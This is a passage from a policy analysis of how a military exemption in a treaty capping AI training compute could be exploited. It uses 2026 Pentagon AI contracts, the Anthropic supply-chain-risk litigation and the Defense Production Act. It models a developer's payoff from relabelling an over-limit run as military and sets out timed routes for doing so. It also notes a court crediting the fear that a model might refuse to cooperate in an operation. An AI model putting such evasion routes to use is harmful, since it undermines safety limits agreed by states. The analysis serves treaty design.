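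After public criticism, the two sides added language on 2 March against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that they had agreed on the text but not formally signed it. OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need "a new agreement" to use its services. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the same step as "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The difference would matter to an inspector, because a modification can widen a model's military uses under a contract number already on file.

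In May 2026, the Pentagon announced a larger set of agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI systems on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Noury, *Military Times*). SpaceX was included because it had merged with xAI earlier in the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so the agreements covered three of the four original companies. The Pentagon did not answer a question about the financial terms, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network contracts of the companies other than OpenAI.

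All of these deals concern deployment, meaning where the military may run a model and for what purposes. The Pentagon announced no training project alongside them.

### Anthropic's exclusion

Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. On 24 February, according to Warren, Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. He threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from defense work, or to compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry in an emergency. He chose the first and formally notified the company in early March. Warren pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic's models endangered national security and the second that they were essential to it.

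The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one of them, finding it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different result to the second statute. The majority read it as requiring no hostile motive, so the Pentagon's reasonable fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation was enough.

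The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Reuters. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the designation "came first, with rationales supplied after the fact", since Hegseth had announced it four days before he signed the formal finding, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to one.

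The dispute bears on training limits in two ways. First, it shows how quickly a model's military role can change. The Pentagon made Anthropic's Claude models a central part of its classified work, then ordered their removal within months. Second, a court made a finding about who controls a military model. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, but the majority still held that the company could influence the model because it had trained it and could in theory send updates.

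### Military-tuned models

Other companies' models have replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Users of Maven, the military's main data-analysis and targeting system, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to xAI's Grok. Government-tuned versions of frontier models had also recently become available on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, but the results so far were modest. One official said that because users couldn't build agents there, work that took 20 minutes at home with Claude took four hours on government systems.

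Vincent does not explain how the companies tuned these models, but Claude Gov gives some idea of what a variant involves. The commentator thezvi, relying partly on unnamed sources, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic improved Claude Gov's handling of classified material, customized it for national security skills, and gave it its own refusals and monitoring software. These changes are consistent with post-training a general-purpose base model and would not require a separate pre-training run.

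The variants matter to any exemption because the extra training that turns a general model into Claude Gov or a "Mission Model" is the part of the work that a defense ministry can honestly claim as its own. A treaty that counts each training run separately could exempt only that extra training and still apply its limit to the base model.

### What the money would buy

The table compares the size of the agreements with the $4.2 billion cost of the example run. It counts every dollar as spent on renting chips, which is generous because some of the money would go to engineers, briefings and software.

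| Payment | Share of the example run's cost | Computation it would rent |
|---|---|---|
| First obligation to OpenAI, $2.0 million | about 0.05% | 1.4×10^24 FLOP |
| One agreement's ceiling, $200 million | about 5% | 1.4×10^26 FLOP |
| All four ceilings, $800 million | about 19% | 5.8×10^26 FLOP |

The first obligation would pay for one hour of the example developer's 87-day run on a million chips. The full ceiling would pay for about four days. Even if one developer received all four ceilings, the money would not pay for enough computation to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit.

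Under the stricter proposals, $200 million would rent 14 times the computation that Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow, and the $2.0 million would be enough to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. With a limit that low, a defense ministry could pay for an entire forbidden run with a contract of this size, and comparing the contract's value with the run's cost would no longer expose a false claim.

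The ceiling is also about enough to pay for a military variant. Post-training would cost about $42 million if it took 1% of the example run's computation, the older estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, and $168 million if it took 4%. Both amounts fit under the ceiling, which makes tuning a far more plausible use of the money than pre-training, though it doesn't prove the Pentagon paid for tuning.

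We found no released document or news report showing that any of the four agreements paid to train a base model, or that a company used one to avoid a limit on training. The United States had no such limit. However, the government has blacked out the later deliverables and the signed text on "Mission Models", and the prices of the May 2026 deals are unknown. The missing information could include a payment for pre-training, although the spending on public record would cover very little of a frontier run.

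### The papers under the four tests

If one of the four companies had carried out the example run and handed these papers to an inspector, they would provide much of the evidence needed to pass a loose use test. The classified-network deals show that the armed forces intended to use the companies' models, and Michael's remarks show that they did. Some of that use would satisfy even a rule limited to combat. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in the Iran war. However, the papers don't link the military's use to a particular run. "ChatGPT" and "Grok" are product names that cover many models, so the inspector would need the developer's technical records to tell which base model the military was using and which run had produced it.

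The Claude case shows another weakness of the use test. By 20 November, Michael had told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's report. A run that produced a Claude model might therefore have counted as military in 2025 and civilian a year later, even though the computation had not changed.

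Under a test based on who operates a training run or where it takes place, the papers mostly count against an exemption. The companies do the work, and OpenAI runs its models and safety software in the cloud. The appeals court's reasoning about Anthropic also suggests that the company trains the model. OpenAI's engineers may work at military commands, but only to help people use a finished system. It is unclear whether the Pentagon holds copies of any model's parameters, a question that Jack Shanahan, a former head of its AI center, raised in comments to DefenseScoop in 2025. Even if it does, holding a copy would not mean that it had trained the model.

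The money test depends on what "funds" means. If any payment to the developer counts, $2.0 million is enough, and its source, a research and development budget line, would help the government's case. If the ministry must have paid for the run itself, the papers do not prove that it did, because a fixed payment for a prototype does not show how the company spent the money. If the ministry must have paid for most of the run, even the full ceiling, spent entirely on chips, would be far too little.

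The papers would cause the most argument over the purpose test. A developer could point to the aim of military advantage, the "refinement of frontier AI models" and the briefings that were meant to inform development. These show that the Pentagon wanted better models and expected some influence over them. If a rule exempted any run "for national defense", this evidence might well be enough, at least for a run that began after the agreement was signed. If the rule required an exclusively military purpose, the claim would fail because the Pentagon's CDAO announced the awards as a way to use technology that the companies were already selling commercially.

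## Who gains from relabelling a run

A developer that relabelled its training run as defense work would gain more from civilian business than from the Pentagon, whose 2025 agreements would cover little of the example run's cost. If a treaty limited every competitor to 10^27 FLOP, a developer that trained with three times as much could offer a model that the treaty forbade its rivals to build. The developer's government, which would decide whether to grant the military label, might gain as well.

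### The developer's calculation

A developer can compare relabelling with its lawful alternative, a civilian model trained just under the limit. The comparison depends on six quantities:

- V: the extra civilian value of the over-limit model, after paying for the extra computation
- r: the share of V that the developer still earns despite the military label
- M: the defense revenue that comes with the label
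- C: the added cost of defense status, which the developer pays whether or not the label survives
- q: the chance that someone with the authority to do so rejects the label
- L: the loss if that happens

On average, relabelling pays when

(1 − q)(rV + M) > qL + C

The left side is the expected gain. With probability 1 − q, the label holds, and the developer keeps its share of the civilian value and collects the defense revenue. The right side is the cost of defense status plus the expected loss from rejection.

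Nobody has published real values for such a decision, so every number here is an assumption. In billions of dollars, let V = 20, M = 0.2, C = 1 and L = 10, and let r = 0.5 and q = 0.2. The left side is 0.8 × 10.2 = 8.16 and the right side is 2 + 1 = 3, so the developer expects to gain about $5 billion. If the label stopped it from earning any of the civilian value, r would be 0 and the left side would fall to 0.16, while the right side would stay at 3.

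A V of $20 billion is large but not absurd. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI put its annualized revenue at $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of 2026. Price cuts and other products contributed to that growth, and revenue is not profit, but a better model can be worth billions. An L of $10 billion would cover the example run's $4.2 billion cost and leave $5.8 billion for penalties and lost business.

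The break-even value of r is ((qL + C) ÷ (1 − q) − M) ÷ V. With the starting numbers it is about 0.18, so the developer gains from relabelling if it can keep more than about 18% of the civilian value. If q doubles to 0.4, the break-even value rises to about 0.41.

| Change from the starting numbers | Left side | Right side | Does relabelling pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.16 | 3 | Yes |
| No civilian value (r = 0) | 0.16 | 3 | No |
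| A fifth of the civilian value (r = 0.2) | 3.36 | 3 | Barely |
| Twice the chance of rejection (q = 0.4) | 6.12 | 5 | Yes |
| Twice the loss (L = 20) | 8.16 | 5 | Yes |
| No defense revenue (M = 0) | 8.00 | 3 | Yes |

Penalties alone are a weak deterrent at these odds. With a 20% chance of rejection, L would have to reach about $36 billion before the developer gave up. That is more than the $33.24 billion that Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Raising the chance of rejection works better because it also reduces the expected gain. With L at $10 billion, the developer would stop once q passed about 46%.

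The formula assumes the developer is indifferent to risk. A company that would be ruined by a $10 billion loss should want better odds than these, while one that expects to fail unless it catches up with a rival might accept worse. V also shrinks for each developer if several relabel their runs, because much of the extra value comes from selling a model that nobody else has.

### Why the defense revenue matters little

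Removing M altogether moves the break-even r only from about 0.18 to 0.19. Even the full $200 million ceiling would equal less than two days of OpenAI's current sales and a little over one day of Anthropic's. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which cites a person familiar with the figures. Anthropic reported about $17 billion, though the two companies count revenue differently. Contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

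A developer that relabels a training run needs the contract mainly as evidence that the run is for defense, so it might even accept a loss on the contract to protect the model's civilian value.

Defense revenue could become much larger. Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026) describes ten-year Army agreements with ceilings of $10 billion for Palantir, a data-analysis company, and $20 billion for Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. If an AI developer won an agreement the size of Anduril's and the Army spent the full amount evenly over ten years, defense revenue (M) would be $4 billion over two years, a generous estimate of a frontier model's commercial life. With the other numbers unchanged, relabelling would then pay even if r were zero, because M would only have to exceed $3.75 billion.

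But an army that paid $4 billion for a model would cover nearly the whole cost of the example run, and with no civilian earnings, the run would be military in substance as well as in name. A contract's ceiling is also only a maximum, and actual spending can be far lower. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of his company's agreement, "There's no money attached to it, this is just a contract vehicle."

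### Earning from a model that nobody can buy

A ban on selling the exempt model would not reduce r to zero, because the developer could still use it internally. The model could write software, propose experiments and check results for the developer's next lawful product, and customers would pay for the improved product.

Developers already use their current models this way. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing says its models write "a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research" (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the filing as making this the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. The quotation comes from a list of risks, where companies have legal reasons to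 mention every dependence, and thezvi's reading is one person's interpretation. Still, both suggest that a frontier developer would value a stronger model for its own research even if it could never sell access to it.

If internal use were worth a fifth of V, relabelling would still be the better choice under the starting assumptions, by 3.36 to 3. The true share could be lower, since a civilian research team would find it awkward to use an exempt model shut inside a military facility. It could also be higher, because faster research improves every later model. An outsider would struggle to measure the share because, unlike sales, ideas from the exempt model can reach a civilian project without leaving records. A researcher can carry them over without copying a file.

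### What defense status would cost

Defense status adds to C through secure buildings, separate networks and time spent on security clearances. It also reduces r by restricting who may use the model. With V at $20 billion, each 0.1 reduction in r loses $2 billion if the label holds, which is twice the assumed C.

A government can reduce r quickly. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid compliance problems. The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions, according to Mint.

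The government chose to treat those commercial models as a security matter. If a developer had certified its model as a defense asset to get an exemption, its government would have had a stronger argument for the same order, and the developer could hardly have objected that the model was an ordinary consumer product.

The government might also claim part of the technology or of the company. Under the Pentagon's ordinary procurement rules, the government's rights in software grow with its share of the development cost. A treaty that required majority military funding would therefore push a developer towards giving up some control over the model. Other transaction agreements let the parties negotiate these rights, so a developer with a strong bargaining position could keep more control. Government ownership of the company is a more distant concern, but RUSI reports that Trump and other officials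 have favored taking equity stakes in AI companies, following the government's 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Nolan lists possible nationalization among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus.

The evidence on lost customers is mixed. When Anthropic formed a national security advisory council in August 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* warned that ties to the Pentagon might alienate some users, but gave no figures. A year later, according to Nolan, the company's prospectus warned investors of the opposite risk, that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter and around 47% in the third, according to The Straits Times. If either the ties or the dispute put customers off, the effect was too small to stop that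 growth.

Foreign customers are probably more sensitive to a military label than domestic ones. RUSI argues that the June cut-off strengthened the case for other countries to build their own models, because it showed that allies could lose access overnight if Washington wished. It mentions a British coalition, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". A foreign bank that worries about losing access to a commercial American model has more reason to worry if the developer has registered the model as military. A developer with many foreign customers should therefore expect a lower r than one that sells mostly at home.

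RUSI also says that developers may gain an advantage in procurement by giving the US government early access to their models, which would offset some of these costs. Being a trusted partner could be worth more to them than what they give up by granting access. If defense status brought the same advantage, a developer might regard part of C as a marketing expense.

Staff objections have stopped military AI work before. In 2018, Google let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage, lapse after thousands of employees signed a letter against it. But Google accepted a Pentagon agreement in 2025, so staff objections evidently constrain it less now. Relabelling might also provoke less opposition than a weapons project, because the engineers would keep doing the same general-purpose work. Still, employees who supported the training limit could be angrier than those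 who dislike military customers, since their employer would be using a defense contract to escape a safety rule.

Restrictions on use look like the most serious of these costs, because V is much larger than the other amounts. But the government that wrote the restrictions could relax them if it wanted the developer to succeed.

### The state on both sides

A treaty binds states, and each state must make its own companies comply. Here, the same state also grants the exemption. Its armed forces would get a stronger model, its treasury would collect tax on the developer's profits, and it might gain ground on foreign rivals. Most of the immediate harm would fall on other countries that had kept their own developers under the limit. The government could therefore help the developer evade the limit instead of enforcing it.

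A developer whose government wants the run has little reason to fear rejection at home, so q becomes mainly the chance that another state or a treaty body rejects the label. If the treaty gives neither of them the power to do so, q is close to zero. The break-even r then falls from 0.18 to 0.04, meaning the developer needs to keep only 4% of the civilian value. The government could also reduce L by promising to cover the developer's losses, and C by lending it a secure site.

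The government might be the one to propose relabelling a run. RUSI, writing about early government access to models, observes that a company recently designated a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse officials' requests. A defense ministry could use the same pressure to make a reluctant developer present its next run as military. The arrangement would look voluntary on paper, and a foreign inspector could not tell from the contract who had proposed it.

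Offices within a government can also have different interests. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) describes a 27 October agreement that offers federal, state and local agencies a 40% discount on Claude, even though the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Similarly, a foreign ministry that spent years negotiating a training limit might well oppose a defense ministry that wanted to get around it. Whether that opposition mattered would depend on which office had to sign the declaration.

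### Two states that expect the worst

A government that grants a doubtful label also has to consider how its rivals will react. Suppose two leading AI states, A and B, have signed the treaty, and each can either keep its general-purpose runs under the limit or relabel them. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the limit | B relabels |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
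| A relabels | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A scores 4 by relabelling and 3 by keeping it. If B relabels, A scores 1 by relabelling and 0 by keeping the limit. Whatever B does, A scores higher by relabelling, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, both relabel and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept the limit.

The result depends on the score of 4 for being the only state with an over-limit model. A government that signed the treaty because it feared losing control of such a model may not want to be the only one to build it. If the score is 2 instead, each state prefers to keep the limit as long as the other does, and to relabel only if the other relabels. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

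Let p be the probability A assigns to B relabelling. Keeping the limit gives A an average score of 3(1 − p), while relabelling gives it 2(1 − p) + p = 2 − p. Keeping the limit is better as long as p is below one half. Above that, A relabels even though it would rather have the treaty work, and once A has relabelled, B has the same reason to do so.

A military exemption makes it harder for A to estimate p. From outside, a genuine military run and a relabelled one can look identical, since both use large clusters at closed sites. Suppose A initially sees a 30% chance that B will relabel, and a 40% chance that B will conduct a large, genuine military run if it intends to respect the limit on civilian runs. If B then announces a large military run, A should raise its estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 52%. That is above one half, so A relabels, even though B's declaration may have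 been honest.

These numbers fall near the threshold by design, and a state that trusted its rival more would not cross it. But they show how an exemption could undermine a treaty even if no one has abused the exemption.

### Military-civil fusion

American officials estimating p for China would probably start with military-civil fusion, Beijing's strategy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization. The best public evidence comes from procurement records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organizations won one or more of them.

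Traditional defense suppliers still led this procurement, but CSET found that newer vendors and research institutions appeared to play "a consequential role as well". Army Recognition, a defense trade publication, reports that 764 of the contracts in the study went to nontraditional vendors. Examples in the South China Morning Post include a Chengdu drone maker that sold the PLA a complete combat system and a leading Beijing university that worked on coordination and targeting for groups of drones.

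According to The Decoder, the government also uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage civilian technology firms to repurpose their products for the military. This support would reduce C in the developer's calculation, and a large enough subsidy would make defense status a source of income. A lack of demand seems unlikely to be a problem, since *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years.

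A company that foreign governments already treat as military has less to lose by accepting the label at home. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Asia Times. The list restricts their access to American defense contracts.

The records show that a Chinese ministry could easily find a genuine military customer for a civilian developer's model, and a loosely worded exemption would require little more than that. They do not show that China would relabel a frontier training run. The published examples concern drones, navigation data and virtual training, none of which requires 10^27 FLOP. Buying from civilian companies is also a normal way for an army to get technology it cannot make itself.

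Chinese officials could assemble a similar file on the United States from the Pentagon's agreements with the four developers, its "commercial-first approach", and the Army's agreements with Palantir and Anduril. The Decoder notes that some of the Chinese methods mirror American programs. Each side could therefore interpret the other's ordinary procurement as preparation for relabelling, and raise its estimate of p without any evidence of bad faith.

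### What a state would lose

A government that wanted the treaty has a reason to refuse a doubtful label. If it mainly fears that nobody could control a sufficiently capable model, its own over-limit run is part of the danger. Finke compares this with nuclear arms control, where strong belief in the danger led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as expensive or as intrusions on their sovereignty. He expects states that believe strongly in the risks of AI to care less about preserving sovereignty in an agreement. Such states would also be more likely to see the two-state game as an assurance game.

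However, a government can change its beliefs after signing a treaty, or be replaced. New leaders who thought the dangers were exaggerated would inherit the exemption and the power to grant it. They could begin relabelling runs without having to explain why the government no longer supported the treaty.

The advantage from relabelling may also be brief. A rival would probably notice the example run well before it finished. If the rival had enough chips and started its own run on the day the first crossed the limit, it would finish about a month behind. A state with few rivals in computing power could expect a longer advantage. Finke assumes American models are around seven months ahead of China's. If China could not gather enough chips for a run of the same size, the United States would have more to gain from relabelling alone, and China would have more reason to suspect it of doing so.

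The other restraint is reputation, which a military label weakens. A government accused of relabelling a run can say that the details of its defense program are secret, whereas an open breach is hard to dispute. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI continue to gain from trading with states that lack it, though he is uncertain that they will. A government that expected an over-limit model to make its economy largely self-sufficient would therefore have less to fear from other states' distrust. It would also have the strongest reason to approve the run.

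## How a run is moved under the exemption

A government that wants an over-limit run to go ahead still needs grounds for telling other states that the run is military. It could sign a defense contract before training begins, amend an existing agreement during training, or claim the finished model afterwards. It could also divide the project by treating only the later part of training as military or by putting the chips on military land. No treaty with a training limit is in force, so nobody has used these routes to escape one. The contracts, leases and emergency powers these routes would rely on exist, but the idea that governments could use them to relabel a run is an inference.

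### One run, five routes

The dates below are invented. The example run uses 3×10^27 FLOP and takes place in the spring of 2030, under a treaty that forbids civilian runs above 10^27 FLOP. The developer would need only one of the routes.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2029 | The developer's board approves the run as the basis of its next consumer model |
| 1 February 2030 | **Contract before training:** the defense ministry orders the model |
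| 1 March | Training starts. **Military site:** the chips are on an army base |
| 20 March | **Amendment during training:** the ministry adds the run to an older agreement |
| 28 March | **Split run:** the developer ends the civilian run at 9.5×10^26 FLOP and continues it as military post-training |
| 29 March | Total computation passes 10^27 FLOP |
| 26 May | Training ends at 3×10^27 FLOP |
| 10 June | **Claim after training:** a new contract or a government order covers the finished model |

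### A contract before training

In December the developer has a commercial plan, a budget and a reservation for one million chips. In February the ministry, which would have bought access to the model anyway, signs a contract that lists the base model as a deliverable and national defense as the purpose. On 1 March the engineers start the run they had planned in December, with the same code, data and chips.

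The run now has a military customer and a written military purpose from its first day, which is enough to pass a loosely worded use or purpose test. If the ministry pays anything towards the training, the run also passes a loosely worded money test.

Most of this is ordinary procurement, since militaries often buy things that companies would have made anyway. But the contract in this example needs an unusual clause, such as a promise to deliver a base model trained with at least 3×10^27 FLOP. The published parts of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements contain no such clause.

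The weakness of this arrangement is that board minutes, loan documents and sales forecasts from before February would show that the run was meant for a consumer product. An inspector who obtained them could check whether the contract had changed the run's size, data or schedule. If it had changed none of these, the ministry had in effect bought a copy of a civilian model.

A developer that anticipated this could mention defense in its plans from the start, or sign a broad agreement years earlier and place each new run under it, so that there would be no purely civilian plan to compare with the contract. I expect a careful developer to choose this route because it lets the developer prepare the evidence before anyone asks for it. The route still fails if the exemption requires exclusively military use, since the developer intends to sell the model to the public.

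### An amendment during training

In this case, the developer starts the run on 1 March without an exemption. It already has a small defense agreement, perhaps for a prototype based on an earlier model, and on 20 March the two sides amend that agreement to include the new base model. By then the chips have performed about 6.9×10^26 FLOP, or 23% of the run, all of it lawful for a civilian developer. Training continues while officials sign the amendment, and when the total passes the limit on 29 March, the run is nominally defense work.

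Waiting also lets the developer learn more about the model before deciding. Engineers regularly save and test checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so by 20 March they should have a better idea of whether the finished model will justify the burdens of defense status. If it looks disappointing, the developer can stop below the limit and never ask for the exemption.

If the negotiations are slow, the developer can pause on 28 March, keep the latest checkpoint and resume after the ministry signs, so the negotiations can take longer than the four weeks between the start of the run and the limit. Leaving a million chips idle at $2 an hour would cost $48 million a day, but the developer could use them for other work in the meantime.

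There is a documented precedent for widening a defense contract by amendment. The Pentagon and OpenAI amended their 2025 agreement within months to widen its scope, but the published text of those amendments does not add a training run.

An amendment has a signature date, which an inspector could compare with the developer's training logs. The parties could declare the amendment effective from 1 March, but the signature date would still show when they agreed to it, unless someone falsified it. They would also have to explain why an agreement for a prototype now covered a $4.2 billion computation. Competitors might object that the ministry had awarded a new contract without inviting other bids. If the treaty fixed a run's status on the day the run began, an amendment signed later could not change it.

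### A new contract for a finished model

Suppose instead that the developer keeps training past the limit and finishes on 26 May. By then it has been in breach for 58 days. On 10 June the ministry signs a contract to use the model, and the government tells the other parties that the run produced a military system. The model's parameters haven't changed since 26 May. If the ministry uses the model through the cloud, the developer doesn't have to deliver a copy.

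This can work under the sample use test, which sets no date for the military's use. The government would argue that use in June makes the March computation lawful. Under a purpose test, the contract is poor evidence because the parties signed it two weeks after the computation ended. The developer's logs would show the breach, and nobody called the run military until more than ten weeks after it crossed the limit.

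A developer would be reckless to plan on this route, because it would spend $4.2 billion before knowing whether the ministry would help. The route makes more sense as a way to rescue a run, for example after another state has detected it and asked about it.

Governments can quickly change the legal position of a finished model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came three days after the models' release and lasted 18 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). But that order restricted who could use the models and contained no claim about why Anthropic had trained them, while retroactive reclassification requires that kind of claim about the past.

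### A government order for a finished model

A government could also order the developer to supply the model. In the United States, the obvious law to use is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a senior defense official described the idea as forcing the company to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people who described a threat to use the software even if the company refused. The Congressional Research Service's October review lists the government's actions against Anthropic and includes no order under the Act. The public record therefore supports the claim that the government threatened to use the Act, but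 not that it did so. The dispute was also about the terms for using an existing model, not the status of a training run.

What such an order could achieve depends on what it demands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates three powers in the same section of the Act:

- **Priority.** The president can require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.
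- **Compelled contracts.** The president can require a capable company to accept and perform a contract.
- **Allocation.** The president can distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Governments have barely used this power since the Korean War.

The first power fits an existing model best. The Pentagon could move to the front of the queue for a product that every customer can buy. It is less clear whether the Pentagon could also remove the developer's rules on use. Rozenshtein explains that the government would call a model without those rules the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. He thinks the breadth of the allocation power may favor the government but doesn't consider the question settled.

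An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. A Commerce Department regulation lets companies reject orders for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. The government could reply that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger statute to rely on than it had against Apple, but a company could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech.

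These limits would do little to prevent relabelling, because they are objections that an unwilling company can raise in court. A developer that wanted its model to count as military would comply. It might even ask for the order, so that it could tell its staff and foreign customers it had no choice. The government might not need to issue an order at all. Rozenshtein cites the former military appeals judge James Baker, who observed that merely having such a power can give a government enough leverage to get what it wants. The record would then contain only a contract that appeared voluntary.

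An order dated 10 June would still prove only that the government wanted the model in June, not who commissioned the run or what the developer intended in March. It also could not settle the treaty question, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a state may not invoke its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

An order issued during training would be more useful to the developer. Section 4557 of title 50 of the US Code protects companies from damages and penalties for acts that result from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the government ordered the developer on 20 March to complete the model, the developer could claim this protection at home for everything it did after the limit. An order issued in June would not protect training done in April, because that training could not have resulted from the order. The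 protection would reduce the developer's loss if someone rejected the label, but it would not bind other states.

The president can also use the Act to officially designate a civilian industry as essential to national defense. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes such a finding for domestic petroleum production, refining and logistics, although nearly all petroleum users are civilians. The finding allows the Secretary of War to make purchases and give financial support to related projects. A similar finding about AI computing, published before a run began, would give a developer a government statement of defense purpose and a possible source of military money. No one has tested whether Section 303 would cover a training run.

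Congress renews the Act for short periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress extended it in December 2025 until 30 September 2026, and that section 4557 does not expire with the rest. An August draft of a funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would extend the Act to 11 December. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap funding bill became law in early September and runs to the same day. If the final text kept the draft's extension, the Act's main powers will lapse on that date unless Congress acts again. A developer planning a run for 2030 could not be sure the president would have those powers.

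### A civilian stage and a military stage

The developer might claim that only the later part of the run is military. Around midday on 28 March, with 9.5×10^26 FLOP completed, it saves a checkpoint and declares the civilian run finished, just below the limit. It then loads the same checkpoint onto the same chips and continues training for 59 days under a contract for "military post-training". This second stage uses 2.05×10^27 FLOP, about 68% of the total, and costs about $2.8 billion.

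Some military post-training is real. Anthropic adapted Claude for government customers, and the Pentagon has bought work on OpenAI's "Mission Models". Nothing public suggests that either company put two-thirds of a model's computation into a military version. The developer in this example labels most of an ordinary pre-training run as military post-training, which is a much smaller activity.

The usefulness of the military exemption depends on how the treaty counts computation. If each run has its own limit, the developer can split the training into four civilian runs of 7.5×10^26 FLOP and does not need a military label. If the treaty adds up all the computation that went into a model, those four runs together exceed the limit, and the developer has a reason to make the later ones military. Adding up the stages therefore stops developers from avoiding the limit by splitting the training,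 but it makes the exemption more valuable to them.

Depending on how a treaty defines post-training, a developer could shelter even more of a run. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website defines pre-training as the initial optimization of a model before any "task- or domain-specific adaptation", and post-training as any training run that follows it. A developer could spend one day adapting the checkpoint to military documents, return to its general data, and argue that everything after that day was post-training. Under this draft, the argument would hurt the developer, because post-training has a lower limit and armed forces have no standing exemption. In a treaty that exempted military post-training, the same wording would shelter two-thirds of the example run.

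The draft also treats any further training of a model created before the treaty as post-training, which is a sensible way to stop developers from building on their older models under the higher limit. But if military post-training were exempt, a developer could take any model that existed when the treaty took effect and train it without limit for a military customer.

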